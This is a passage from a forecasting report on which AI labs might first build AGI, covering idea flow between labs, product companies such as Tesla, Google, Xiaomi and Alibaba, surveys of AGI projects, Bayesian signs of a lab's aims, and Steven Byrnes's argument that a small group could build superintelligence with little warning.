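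Secrecy also means that ideas flow mostly from outside labs to the leaders. Anthropic's researchers can read DeepSeek's report and run its code, while DeepSeek's researchers have no comparable report on Claude. Leading labs can also hire the inventors, as OpenAI did with Jordan soon after he developed Muon. Outside labs still learn something when people leave the leaders or when a leader releases a model like gpt-oss. But if outside labs have less of the leaders' work to build on, their ideas will probably become less useful to the leaders over time.

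### Did the idea need that particular lab?

Even a correct table of where ideas originated can't show how much later the leading labs would have had each idea without its inventor. Cottier and colleagues found that several papers sometimes introduce similar ideas. For example, researchers disagree about who first moved normalisation to an earlier point in each layer of the Transformer. The survey that Cottier and colleagues used credits a 2018 paper by Baevski and Auli at Facebook, but Nvidia's researchers cited two other models, from OpenAI and Google. Similarly, DeepSeek cites both Meta's 2024 paper and a 2020 paper for multi-token prediction.

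On-policy distillation is an even closer case. Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua and Microsoft published their version in June 2023, and a team that included Google DeepMind researchers published a similar one later that month. DeepSeek credits Gu and colleagues and a 2025 article by the challenger lab Thinking Machines. Without the Tsinghua group, Google would still have had the idea, and everyone else could have read about it within weeks.

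## Do labs with narrow product aims matter for general AI?

Two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020) prompted readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, to discuss which companies might build something similar. Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and about the same on buildings and equipment, so any of them could have paid for a model a hundred times larger. Jones feared that Google, Facebook and similar companies would start such projects within months.

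One reader asked why Google hadn't already trained a model like GPT-3 in private. The independent writer Gwern Branwen answered that OpenAI's competitors had plenty of money but lacked conviction. OpenAI was betting on the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes as the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied experience. Gwern wrote in the comments that Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research group, was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for such a bet. He thought it would build a very large model only if it expected to use the model in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind did aim at AGI, but he thought it expected to assemble a mind module by module, over another decade or two.

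Some readers doubted that conviction mattered so much. One pointed out that executives don't need a theory of intelligence to ask why a competitor has something valuable that their own company lacks. A broader objection is that companies pursue profit whatever they believe. By early 2020, Nvidia had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion, apparently without any plan to reach AGI. If making models larger keeps improving products, companies will keep doing it.

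That is probably true in the long run, but profit can take a long time to change a company's direction. Another reader compared the situation to electric cars. Carmakers could have decided to switch at any time in the previous 15 years, and most had barely started. A delay of a few years matters a lot when forecasting who will build AGI first, but much less when asking whether a product company could ever build a strong general model.

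One reader, who had watched talks by Andrej Karpathy, then the head of Tesla's AI work, guessed that Tesla was spending well over $10 million on a single training run, at least twice the computing cost of GPT-3. But as far as Gwern could tell, Tesla was training image-recognition networks on labelled pictures and using its cars to collect more. He called it "extremely unlikely" that Tesla would be relevant to AGI or to progress in the field, because its work was secret and specific to driving.

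### What driving data can teach a model

Tesla's secrecy stops it from supplying ideas to anyone else. Its specialisation is a reason to doubt that it could build general AI first, and Gwern's essay suggests why specialisation might matter so much. A neural network learns whatever is easiest first, usually a superficial pattern. A network that sees only a few sums can memorise the answers, but one that reads a large part of the internet sees far too many to memorise, so a general method of addition becomes the most compact way to predict the text. In the same way, a network that sees enough different kinds of task may learn how to pick up new ones. Gwern offers this as a likely but unproven explanation of how general ability comes from the variety of the data as well as the amount.

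Tesla's cars have recorded a huge amount of video, but nearly all of it shows roads. The training objective is narrow too, because a network can drive perfectly without learning contract law.

The best argument that these labs matter is that some products need general ability as they improve. Once a self-driving car can handle ordinary traffic, most of its remaining mistakes will come from unusual situations, such as a police officer waving cars onto the pavement or a handwritten sign about a flooded road. Handling these takes some understanding of people and language, and a household robot would need much more. In the 2020 discussion, one reader predicted that somebody would soon connect a GPT model to a Tesla and let it drive. Another agreed that scale would help, but expected companies to enlarge their driving networks and train them on more driving data.

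A company whose products need general ability can buy it from another company. A carmaker that wants its cars to hold a conversation, for example, can license a chatbot. Such products bring the developers of general models more customers and money, but they don't show that the carmaker will build a general model of its own.

### Does the model have to fit in the car?

Another reader who replied in 2020 blamed the hardware, suggesting that language models work because they are huge, while Tesla's models have to run on a computer that fits in a car. The reader guessed that a computer ten times as powerful would cut the car's range by dozens of miles and add $9,000 to its price.

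The effect on range is probably smaller than that. If the computer draws 36 watts and the car's 55-kilowatt-hour battery lasts for ten hours of driving, the computer uses 0.7% of the battery. A computer that drew ten times the power would use 6.5%. Another reader made a similar point using the air conditioner, which draws about 3 kilowatts. GPT-3 needed 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages, so at 3 kilowatts it would write about 750 pages an hour.

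Price is a bigger obstacle to running a large model in a car. Most cars are parked for most of the day, which leaves an expensive chip idle, whereas a chip in a data centre can serve other customers when one logs off. The car could use a large model in a data centre instead, but few people would want their steering to depend on a mobile connection.

However, the size of the car's computer doesn't limit the size of the model that a company trains. The company can train a large model in a data centre and use it to teach a smaller one that fits in the car. Tesla already does something similar. According to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it distilled the driving behaviour of its newer cars' software into a version that older cars can run.

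The limit on deployed hardware still affects how much a company wants to spend on training. On a 2025 investor call, Tesla CEO Elon Musk said that Tesla's models were roughly 5% to 10% of the size of Grok, the model from his AI company xAI, and that Grok was meant to reach AGI and could not fit on a car, according to a summary by VectorShift. Training compute grows roughly with a model's size multiplied by the amount of data. If Grok is 10 to 20 times larger and xAI gave it proportionally more data, training it took 100 to 400 times as much compute. A carmaker would have trouble justifying that spending for a model that cars can't run.

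### Do product companies need quick returns?

The usual business argument against counting product labs is that their managers want research to pay for itself soon. One reader in 2020 wasn't sure what Google would do with GPT-3, since it might be only a little better than the model Gmail already used to predict text, and much more expensive. The reader added that few people at Google could approve spending $15 million, and one of them would have to believe in a large market. Another reader replied that a better way of representing the meaning of web pages and advertisements would be worth billions to Google. So even a manager who cared only about this year's search revenue might have had a reason to build a large language model.

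Self-driving companies show that some product companies will wait a very long time for a return. Jones pointed out that Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market than GPT-3. Musk has been promising self-driving Teslas for over a decade, according to Fortune (2026). *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he told shareholders the software was "very close" to letting drivers sleep until they arrived, as he had a year earlier. But investors who are patient about robotaxis might be much less patient if the same company asked for money to build a machine that could do any office job.

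Secrecy is also a weaker argument against product labs as a group than it was against Tesla, because other labs' access to a lab's ideas depends on what it publishes, not on what it sells. Google published the Transformer, which came out of research on translation, while Safe Superintelligence has no product and releases nothing. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Karpathy left OpenAI for Tesla and later returned to OpenAI for a year. Tesla's secrecy could delay the spread of what he learned there, but he would still have that knowledge at OpenAI.

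### How quickly Google changed its mind

Gwern's description of Google was out of date within two years. In January 2021 Google published a model with more than a trillion parameters, though it used only a small part of them for each word. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, according to its paper, a few months after Gwern's comment, but didn't publish that paper until December 2021. Google Brain and other Google researchers followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

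In a 2022 reply to a reader, Gwern wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020. He thought DeepMind had changed fairly quickly, judging by when it seemed to have started Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. He saw less enthusiasm at Facebook's research group, which he said accepted scale grudgingly because it needed publishable results.

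Jones had expected much faster change, but admitted nine months after the original post that far less had happened and that persuading people with large budgets to fund such projects was apparently much harder than expected. The first training run to use close to a hundred times as much compute as GPT-3's was GPT-4's, also by OpenAI, at about 64 times. Google's PaLM 2, released in 2023, used about 22 times as much. So for the first two or three years, Gwern's view that conviction was scarcer than money was closer to the truth than Jones's.

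Gwern's longer forecasts did worse. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he found that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that both of Google's groups were prioritising scale. But he still expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. In a later note he calls this his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT's success alarmed Google so much that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competitor, Gemini.

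Rivals' success can change a product company's aims, so forecasters shouldn't treat them as permanent. But new aims take time to produce results. Google first took the record on Epoch AI's index in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release. xAI narrowly missed the record about two years after its founding in 2023. If those delays are typical, a product company that decided in December 2026 to pursue AGI would be unlikely to lead before 2029. However, two cases are too few to rely on, and Google had advantages that most companies lack, including its own AI chips and some of the best researchers in the field.

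Google is also an imperfect example of a product company that turned to general AI, because it already owned DeepMind, which had always wanted to build AGI. A practical research group can become part of a leading lab, as Google's did, but a company with only such a group may find the change much harder.

### What became of Tesla

Tesla has never owned a lab like DeepMind, so it is a better test of whether a company with a narrow aim moves towards general AI on its own. In mid-2026 its AI work was still mostly for vehicles and robots. Tesla lists two training clusters in Texas, one of more than 90 megawatts and one of more than 115, and describes the larger as supporting software for self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. Its robotaxis were running in seven metropolitan areas, and in six of them some had begun running without a safety driver. It was also installing the first production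 lines for Optimus, its humanoid robot, and planned to use the first robots it produced to collect training data.

Tesla gets its general model from xAI. Its finance chief said in January that Tesla's cars already used Grok, according to Fortune, and a software update in July let Grok make phone calls, play music and adjust the temperature. In a shareholder document quoted by Teslarati, Tesla says it brings AI into the physical world while xAI develops digital products such as Grok. Tesla also announced in the document that it was investing about $2 billion in xAI.

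Gwern's judgement has held up well so far. Tesla hasn't released a general language model to compete with Grok, and none of the eleven parts of DeepSeek-V4 traced earlier came from Tesla. In 2022 Gwern also predicted that self-driving companies would make no major progress in the following two years, however good large models became at planning a robot's movements. He thought that cars couldn't run the largest models, that the safety requirements were extreme, and that companies with many cars and a lot of software already in use would be slow to change. Tesla's robotaxis in Texas and Florida show that it has since made progress on self-driving. They are much weaker evidence about its ability to build AGI, because a system can drive well without being able to do other kinds of work, such as writing a legal brief.

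His verdict left out the possibility that Tesla's resources could end up serving a general lab. Tesla's two clusters have a combined power of more than 205 megawatts, which is already more than FutureSearch expects Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence or AMI Labs to have at the end of 2028, and about as much as it expects for Discovery Loop. Tesla also had $43.5 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to pay for a little over a year of compute and infrastructure at Anthropic's recent rate. A forecaster who counts those four start-ups because they might obtain enough compute should at least consider Tesla, which already has it.

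Only some of these resources could easily be redirected to general AI. The chips in Tesla's training clusters could train a language model, but its car chips are spread across millions of vehicles. Staff who know how to run large clusters could move to work on a general model more easily than specialists in recognising traffic lights. Most of Tesla's money also has other uses. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla plans more than $25 billion of capital spending in 2026, driven mainly by AI, but Tesla says its investments include car factories, batteries and robot production lines as well as compute. The $2 billion it put into a general AI lab would last less than three weeks at Anthropic's rate of spending.

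Tesla and xAI may soon share much more. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February, according to Mint's *Tesla-SpaceX merger*. Tesla's stake in xAI then became SpaceX stock, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*. SpaceX and Tesla are also building a chip factory together. In October, Musk confirmed that the two companies were considering a merger and said they had much to gain from working together on "superintelligence software", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). They had not reached an agreement by early December. The same week, Musk told Tesla's shareholders that the company had to focus on autonomous transport and robotics, which he said mattered most.

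Tesla's dealings with xAI have so far had little to do with sharing AI. Tesla sold xAI $430 million of goods in 2025, mainly large batteries for data centres, according to the news aggregator Particle News, which cites Tesla's amended accounts.

If Tesla and xAI merge, a forecaster should raise their estimate of xAI's chance of building AGI, because xAI would have more money and computers. Giving Tesla a separate chance would count the same resources twice. The same goes for any product company whose most likely contribution to AGI is funding another lab's attempt.

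A product company's chance of reaching AGI first on its own is the chance that it turns seriously to general AI while there is still time to win, multiplied by its chance of being first if it does. If those chances are 10% and 1%, its overall chance is 0.1%, and twenty such companies together have a chance of about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it can make sense to ignore any one carmaker without ignoring all large technology companies that don't currently aim at AGI.

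### Could many narrow systems add up to a general one?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to count product labs even if none of them ever turns to AGI. He argues that a collection of AI services could have general capability even if no single program has it. Companies already build services for particular tasks, such as translating documents or recognising images. Some services also do parts of AI research, such as designing or testing new networks. As these research services improve, developing a service for another task becomes quicker and cheaper. Eventually people could get a good service for almost any task.

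Drexler's argument matters here because AGI, defined as AI that can do most intellectual work, doesn't have to be one program. If a thousand specialised services could together do most of that work, a forecaster who watched only the biggest language models might miss AGI.

Adding more services for driving, phones and translation doesn't by itself make a collection of AI services general. A good translation service, for example, covers only one of a very large number of intellectual tasks. When somebody brings a task that no company anticipated, the collection can help only if it can develop a new service for it. Most of the weight in forecasts therefore belongs to whoever automates AI development, and that is much more likely to be a leading lab or a start-up such as Discovery Loop than a company trying to improve its cars.

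Events since 2019 also count against the idea that specialised services would handle most tasks. In his 2022 review, Gwern wrote that general language models had ended research on text style transfer, the task of rewriting a passage in another style. He had once found automated searches for better network designs promising, but now considered them a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard network. This second failure does more damage to Drexler's argument, because automated design was one of the services supposed to make all the others cheap to build. However, it was an early attempt, and today's models can contribute to research in many more ways.

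Parts of Drexler's picture look right. Today's AI products still hand some jobs to specialised programs, which are often the best tools for them. DeepSeek also trained specialist models for V4 before merging them into one. But it built those specialists itself, as a step towards a general model, and didn't have to wait for a car company or a translation company to supply them.

### General models from companies that sell phones

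In 2026 some companies best known for other products were training general models of their own. Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and cars. In September it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model that ranked near the top among open-weight models. The ranking comes from a comparison that Xiaomi itself presented, though it used scores from Artificial Analysis' index. Huawei, which makes phones, chips and network equipment, and Xiaohongshu, which runs a social media and shopping app, have both claimed perfect olympiad scores for their models. (Olympiads are contests for exceptional school pupils in subjects such as mathematics.)

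The olympiad scores are the companies' own claims, so they deserve less trust than an independent tester's results. How much the scores show depends on how many attempts each model had, who marked the answers, and whether the problems were public when the company trained the model. Even a confirmed perfect score would not distinguish a model that only just solved every problem from one that could have solved much harder ones. Olympiad problems are also short and have definite solutions, unlike most of the intellectual work that AGI would have to do.

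Xiaomi's result is better evidence about general ability because it comes from an index that covers many kinds of task. It suggests that a company can build a strong general model without making AGI its main business. Xiaomi could pay for the work with revenue from its other products, hire people who knew how to train large models, and read what DeepSeek and Moonshot had published. A forecaster who had excluded Xiaomi because it sells phones would have underestimated what it could do.

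It is a mistake to judge a company's AI group by the company's main product. At Xiaomi, a team that improves phone cameras may work alongside a team that trains a general language model, but only the camera team has a narrow aim. A company can also have broad stated ambitions and narrow AI work. Tesla's chief executive talks about superintelligence, while the company uses its own training clusters for cars and robots.

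None of these results shows that a product company can lead. The best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones, so even a top open-weight model can be well behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Xiaomi also had the usual advantages of following other labs. Until it does something no other lab has done, MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a good reason to expect more companies to match AGI soon after somebody builds it, but only a weak reason to expect AGI sooner.

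## How can an outsider tell whether a lab is pursuing general intelligence?

A company's main product is a poor guide to what its AI researchers are trying to build, so a forecaster needs other evidence. The most systematic sources are two surveys that tried to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Both define AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, which is a lower bar than the definition used here.

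### How the surveys worked

For the first survey, Baum searched eight years of the field's own journal, seven years of its conference papers, eleven earlier technical surveys, two online lists and Google. In 2020 the researchers added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, GitHub, where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. These additions supplied 26 of the 39 projects new to the second survey. The researchers also found 25 projects active in 2017 that Baum had missed, bringing the total for that year to at least 70. The field had therefore hardly grown in three years, and most of the apparent growth came from a better search.

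Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project only if it described itself as working on AGI, or did research towards something that people would call AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to show some activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or an updated website. Groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had to say explicitly that they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues set this stricter test because there were too many deep-learning groups to examine one by one, and because experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

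For each project, they recorded the type of institution, the country, any military connections, whether it published its code, its stated goals, its engagement with safety and its size. They judged size mostly by the number of full-time staff. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five people or fewer, and only four had 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. In 2017, Baum had named the same projects as the largest, except for Blue Brain.

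The researchers treat their count of 72 projects as a minimum, because they searched only in English and used only public information. Six of the projects they found in 2020 had already been active in 2017 with no public presence, so they guess that about six more were still hidden. They could also have missed a secret military project. They wanted to measure each project's ability to build AGI but had to use its size instead, which they warn may be misleading.

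### How well did the lists pick the leaders?

OpenAI and DeepMind, now part of two of the three leading companies, were on both lists and among the largest projects each time. Anthropic, the third leader, didn't exist yet. That is a good record, but it owes more to the researchers' measure of size than to their test of aims. All 72 projects passed the test of aims, and the only two that went on to lead were among the four large ones.

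The lists were worse at finding the labs now close behind the leaders. Of the seven followers whose lags this report gave earlier, only Meta was on the 2020 list, through a Facebook project called CommAI. Several of the others didn't exist yet. Alibaba did, but Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects there and at Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none. They also left out Google Brain because its work seemed too narrow, much as Gwern dismissed it that year.

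Conversely, another 39 groups said they were working on AGI or something like it but showed little or no research on it. They make up over a third of all the groups with some claim to be AGI projects. The researchers suspect that some used the term to attract attention online.

### Six signs and how to fake them

Those 39 groups show how easy it is to write a mission statement about general intelligence. A serious lab can also leave the goal unstated, as Thinking Machines did when it avoided mentioning AGI at its launch. Even a sincere statement may be too vague to help. CommAI aimed at "general-purpose artificial agents that are useful for humans in their daily endeavours", which could mean AGI or a good phone assistant.

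Executives have more to lose when they mislead investors, who can sue or sell their shares. But investors may also welcome talk of superintelligence. Alibaba's shares rose 5% on the September day its chief executive spoke of pursuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026), although he also announced a new chip. A company can also talk about superintelligence while doing narrow work, as Tesla does.

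A founder's claim to be pursuing general intelligence is more convincing when made to investors who may not want to hear it. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* describes a four-hour meeting at which Liang Wenfeng told investors that long-term work on AGI came before maximising profit. This kind of evidence isn't available for a lab with no outside investors, as was the case with DeepSeek for years until it first raised outside money in 2026.

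A very large general-purpose training run is evidence that a lab is pursuing general intelligence, and it is hard to fake because the company has to pay for the compute. But a cloud company might do such a run just because customers will pay to use the resulting model. And some labs that do want AGI don't do one, because they can't get enough chips or think that larger language models are the wrong route. Outsiders also often have to guess the size of a run from the model's parameter count, which can mislead them when the model uses only a small part of its network for each word.

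The range of abilities a company tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Once a company has a general model, running it on fifty public tests costs little, so a long list of scores shows only that the company has such a model. A lab may also narrow its work because it wants AGI. According to 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek wouldn't put much into video generation, 3D scene generation or world models. He considers handling images and sound one component of an AI system, not the main route to intelligence. Counting abilities would therefore make DeepSeek look less general than a company that sells a video generator.

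Job advertisements are weak evidence because they are easy to post, and a lab may hire a famous researcher for the publicity. Whether new staff can continue their earlier work is a better clue. In 2020 Marcus Hutter, who had developed a mathematical theory of the most intelligent possible AI, was on leave from his university to work at DeepMind. Staff numbers are less useful. Meta's headcount fell 15% in the year to September 2026, while it greatly increased its spending on AI. A small lab can also be serious about pursuing general intelligence, though it may not get far.

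Spending with no product attached is the most expensive of these signs, and Safe Superintelligence is a clear example. Other start-ups can look the same for a year or two because their product is late. OpenAI and Anthropic would fail this test because they sell a great deal. At a large company, outsiders usually can't tell which spending has no product attached, because the same chips can serve both research and products. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that if superintelligence came later than expected, Meta would use the extra computing power to speed up its main business, according to MGR Online's *ซักเคอร์เบิร์กเปิดวิสัยทัศน์ Meta สู่ยุคซูเปอร์อินเทลลิเจนซ์” ปักธงสร้างห้องแล็บ AI ชั้นนำของโลกยุคถัดไป*, a Thai account of the call. Three months later, Meta cited both its Superintelligence Labs and its core business in a regulatory filing as reasons for a large rise in spending,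 as Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg signals agentic commerce push and major Meta AI rollout* reports.

### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule turns these judgements into a probability. The forecaster starts with the odds that a lab seeks AGI and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each sign:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the lab seeks AGI ÷ chance of the sign if it doesn't)

Suppose that one in five labs of some type seeks AGI, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 60% of the labs that seek AGI have made a large general training run, against 10% of the rest, so the run is six times likelier from a lab that seeks AGI. Finally, suppose that 90% of the first group have an ambitious mission statement and 60% of the second do, a ratio of 1.5. For a lab with both signs,

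1/4 × 6 × 1.5 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of 69%. The training run alone would have given 60%, and the mission statement alone 27%. These inputs are invented, and the starting odds matter as much as the signs. If only one carmaker in a hundred seeks AGI, a carmaker that shows the same two signs has an 8% probability of seeking it.

On these figures, 10% of labs that seek AGI have no ambitious mission statement, compared with 40% of other labs, a ratio of 0.25. The absence of such a statement is therefore fairly strong evidence against a general aim, although its presence is only weak evidence for one. Absence matters because nearly every lab that wants AGI would mention it, but it tells us less about a company that rarely discusses its research.

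Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent among the labs that seek AGI, and also among those that don't, and often they aren't. If a company mentions superintelligence in its mission statement, annual report, results, job advertisements and chief executive's speeches, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each mention would raise the probability from 20% to 65%. But if all five came from one decision by the communications department, they should count as no more than one sign, which would raise the probability only to 27%.

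Expensive signs overlap as well, since a company that makes a huge training run has to spend heavily on data centres or rent them from somebody who does. If heavy spending had a ratio of 4 on its own, multiplying that by 6 for the run would give a probability of 86%. But the ratio for spending should be calculated only among labs that have already made such a run. If 95% of those seeking AGI spend heavily, and so do 90% of the others, the spending adds almost nothing, because its ratio is only 1.06 and the probability is 61%.

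### Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Apple

Meta (2026) says in its third-quarter results that it wants to deliver "personal superintelligence for everyone", and calls its Muse Wonder model "our first frontier model". It spent $34.9 billion on capital investment in the quarter, about $2 billion more than its operations brought in. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion for the whole year.

Meta's "personal superintelligence" may mean something much less than AGI. In January Zuckerberg described AI agents that would know users' history, interests and relationships, and help them shop. After Meta launched an agent called Muse, he told analysts that it had "clear product market fit" and that the company would concentrate on scaling it, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market* (2026). Meta is plainly building general models, but a company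 that only wanted a better assistant and better advertising could have said and done most of this.

DeepSeek's aims are clearer, although the best evidence is a leaked transcript. In it, Liang called products a by-product of the work on AGI, and said his staff were pleased that DeepSeek had cut a price to a quarter of its earlier level. He also described a research plan in which DeepSeek worked on step-by-step reasoning in 2025, is working on agents in 2026, and will turn next to continual learning, so that a model can build up experience as a person does. After that, he expects AI to speed up AI research. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have talked about AGI without giving them a plan they could later check.

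In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found five AI labs at Alibaba, working on city management, speech, vision, language and decision-making, and judged them all narrow. The Jakarta Post's *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was talking about advancing towards superintelligence. Alibaba plans a model two to four times the size of its current flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba (2026) says that Qwen3.8-Max spent a month improving itself through 33 automated rounds of experiments, and that its score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from 40 to 45. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked how much its staff helped.

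Alibaba has obvious commercial reasons for all this. At the same conference, its chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke of "guiding AI from technological breakthroughs toward value creation". The company launched a version of Qwen that same day for phone makers to build into their handsets (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*). The Qwen name covers both a phone product and the company's stated route to superintelligence.

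Apple is the hardest of the four to judge. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign of AGI in Apple's machine-learning journal, and the company's recent AI acquisitions were all for narrow uses. But they noted its reputation for secrecy and its minimal website. If Apple would keep quiet with 70% probability while seeking AGI and 95% probability otherwise, the likelihood ratio for its silence is 0.74, much closer to the neutral value of 1 than the 0.25 for a typical lab.

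The table starts each company at odds of 1 to 4. The ratios are rough judgements, meant only to show how the method works.

| Company | Ratio for what it says | Ratio for what it does | Chance that it seeks AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 (puts AGI before profit and has a plan) | 6 (trains large general models) | 82% |
| Meta | 1.5 (an ambitious but vague aim) | 6 (trains large general models) | 69% |
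| Alibaba | 1.5 (an ambitious but vague aim) | 4 (the same, but cloud customers pay for them) | 60% |
| Apple, on the evidence of 2020 | 0.74 (silence from a secretive company) | 0.44 (no known large general run) | 8% |

The ratios are too rough for the small differences between the top three to mean much. Apple's 8% is too low if the company could have hidden a training run as well as its plans. That figure is also six years out of date, and the same survey reached the same conclusion about Alibaba.

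### Wanting AGI and being able to build it

A lab can be determined to build AGI and still have little chance of succeeding. Most of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey were in that position. DeepSeek is far stronger than they were, but Liang told investors that computing power was its biggest constraint and that the main gap with the United States was in resources rather than know-how. Meta had $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, but its best model in mid-August was eight months behind.

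A lab's chance of coming first is the chance that it is trying multiplied by the chance that it would win if it tried. If the 69% estimate that Meta is trying is right, proof that it was would raise its chance of coming first by less than half. Two well-informed people could easily differ tenfold about Meta's ability, so a forecaster would learn more from its next model than from its next mission statement. For Apple, evidence about aims would be more informative than evidence about ability, because proof that it had turned to AGI would raise its chance more than tenfold, though from a very low level. Evidence about aims would also be more informative for start-ups whose aims are in doubt, such as Discovery Loop, which FutureSearch isn't sure is an AGI company.

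Aims also change, and the surveys give a rough idea of how often. Of the 45 projects Baum found in 2017, 12 had stopped by 2020, or about 10% a year. The later total of 70 gives a lower rate, but most of the added projects came from a search in 2020, when surviving projects were easier to find. Several academic projects ended when their leader retired or moved to other work, and Microsoft absorbed the Canadian start-up Maluuba. Large companies may be steadier because they don't depend on one professor, but a new chief executive could change their aims just as quickly.

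### Does the aim matter if general models make money?

Outsiders may not need to know whether a lab is pursuing general intelligence, because a company could build it just by giving customers what they ask for. Alibaba's revenue from AI products reached 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and had at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). With sales like that, Alibaba would keep training larger general models even if Wu had no interest in superintelligence. Customers will also pay for AI that can do more of their staff's work, and an AI that could do most of that work would be AGI by the definition used here.

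This is mostly right for the next two or three years. A forecaster can look directly at what a company has trained and how well it performs, and doesn't need to know why the company trained it.

A lab's aim matters more when pursuing AGI conflicts with making a profit. A company that cared only about sales might well build the video generators and medical agents that Liang has put aside, and leave continual learning until somebody else had shown that it works. The difference would be greatest if investors lost patience. Zuckerberg has said what Meta would do with its computers if superintelligence were slow to arrive, but a lab like Safe Superintelligence has no other business that could use its computers, so it would have to keep going or close.

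A lab's present aim is much less useful for forecasts that reach into the 2040s. If one project in ten gives up each year, only about one in eight will still be pursuing AGI after 20 years, and companies that show no interest today will have had plenty of time to start.

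## Would a new approach favour labs outside the lead?

Nearly all the evidence for the leaders' advantage comes from language models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the most compute for language models and the staff who know how to train them. If language models can't become AGI, some of that advantage may be worth little, and a forecaster who ranks labs by their language models may be watching the wrong labs. This is the best argument for giving labs outside the lead a high weight.

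### Byrnes's case for a small group

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made an extreme version of the argument in 2025, in the first of two posts on "foom and doom". (Foom is slang for AI suddenly going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability.) He expects a small group to build superintelligence with very few chips and almost no warning.

He starts from a task language models couldn't do without human help: write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. He believes they never will, however much companies improve them, but says he won't argue for this. When a reader objected that hardly any human could pass this test, he replied that it was only an example of what AI still couldn't do, not his definition of AGI.

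The human brain shows that some learning method can do these things. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning method repeated across 100 million similar units. About 25,000 genes have to specify both the cortex and the rest of the body. With this brain, people invented farming, computers and rockets, although evolution hadn't prepared them for any of that. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and nobody has yet found.

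He also guesses that the new method would need less than a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100 chips could supply that in about two months, and tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

The last step explains why there would be so little warning. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written. Byrnes expects the new method to learn more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go from the rules alone. Until it reached human understanding, it would look worse than any chatbot and attract little money. Once it looked impressive, he thinks, it would need only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less. In 2025, he thought superintelligence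 was probably 5 to 25 years away.

If Byrnes is right, a lab's position on today's indexes is almost useless for predicting its chances. But his argument favours outside labs as a group much more than any one of them, because the winner could be almost any of tens of thousands of groups. He also expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code, which the leading labs can read too.

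### What his readers objected

One reader argued that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Early versions would use compute inefficiently, so a developer with a huge cluster could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers would also combine the method with language models, which would make progress more gradual.

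Byrnes replied that adding imitation would hold the new method back. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. He also thinks researchers at the leading labs already know the other useful parts of the brain's design.

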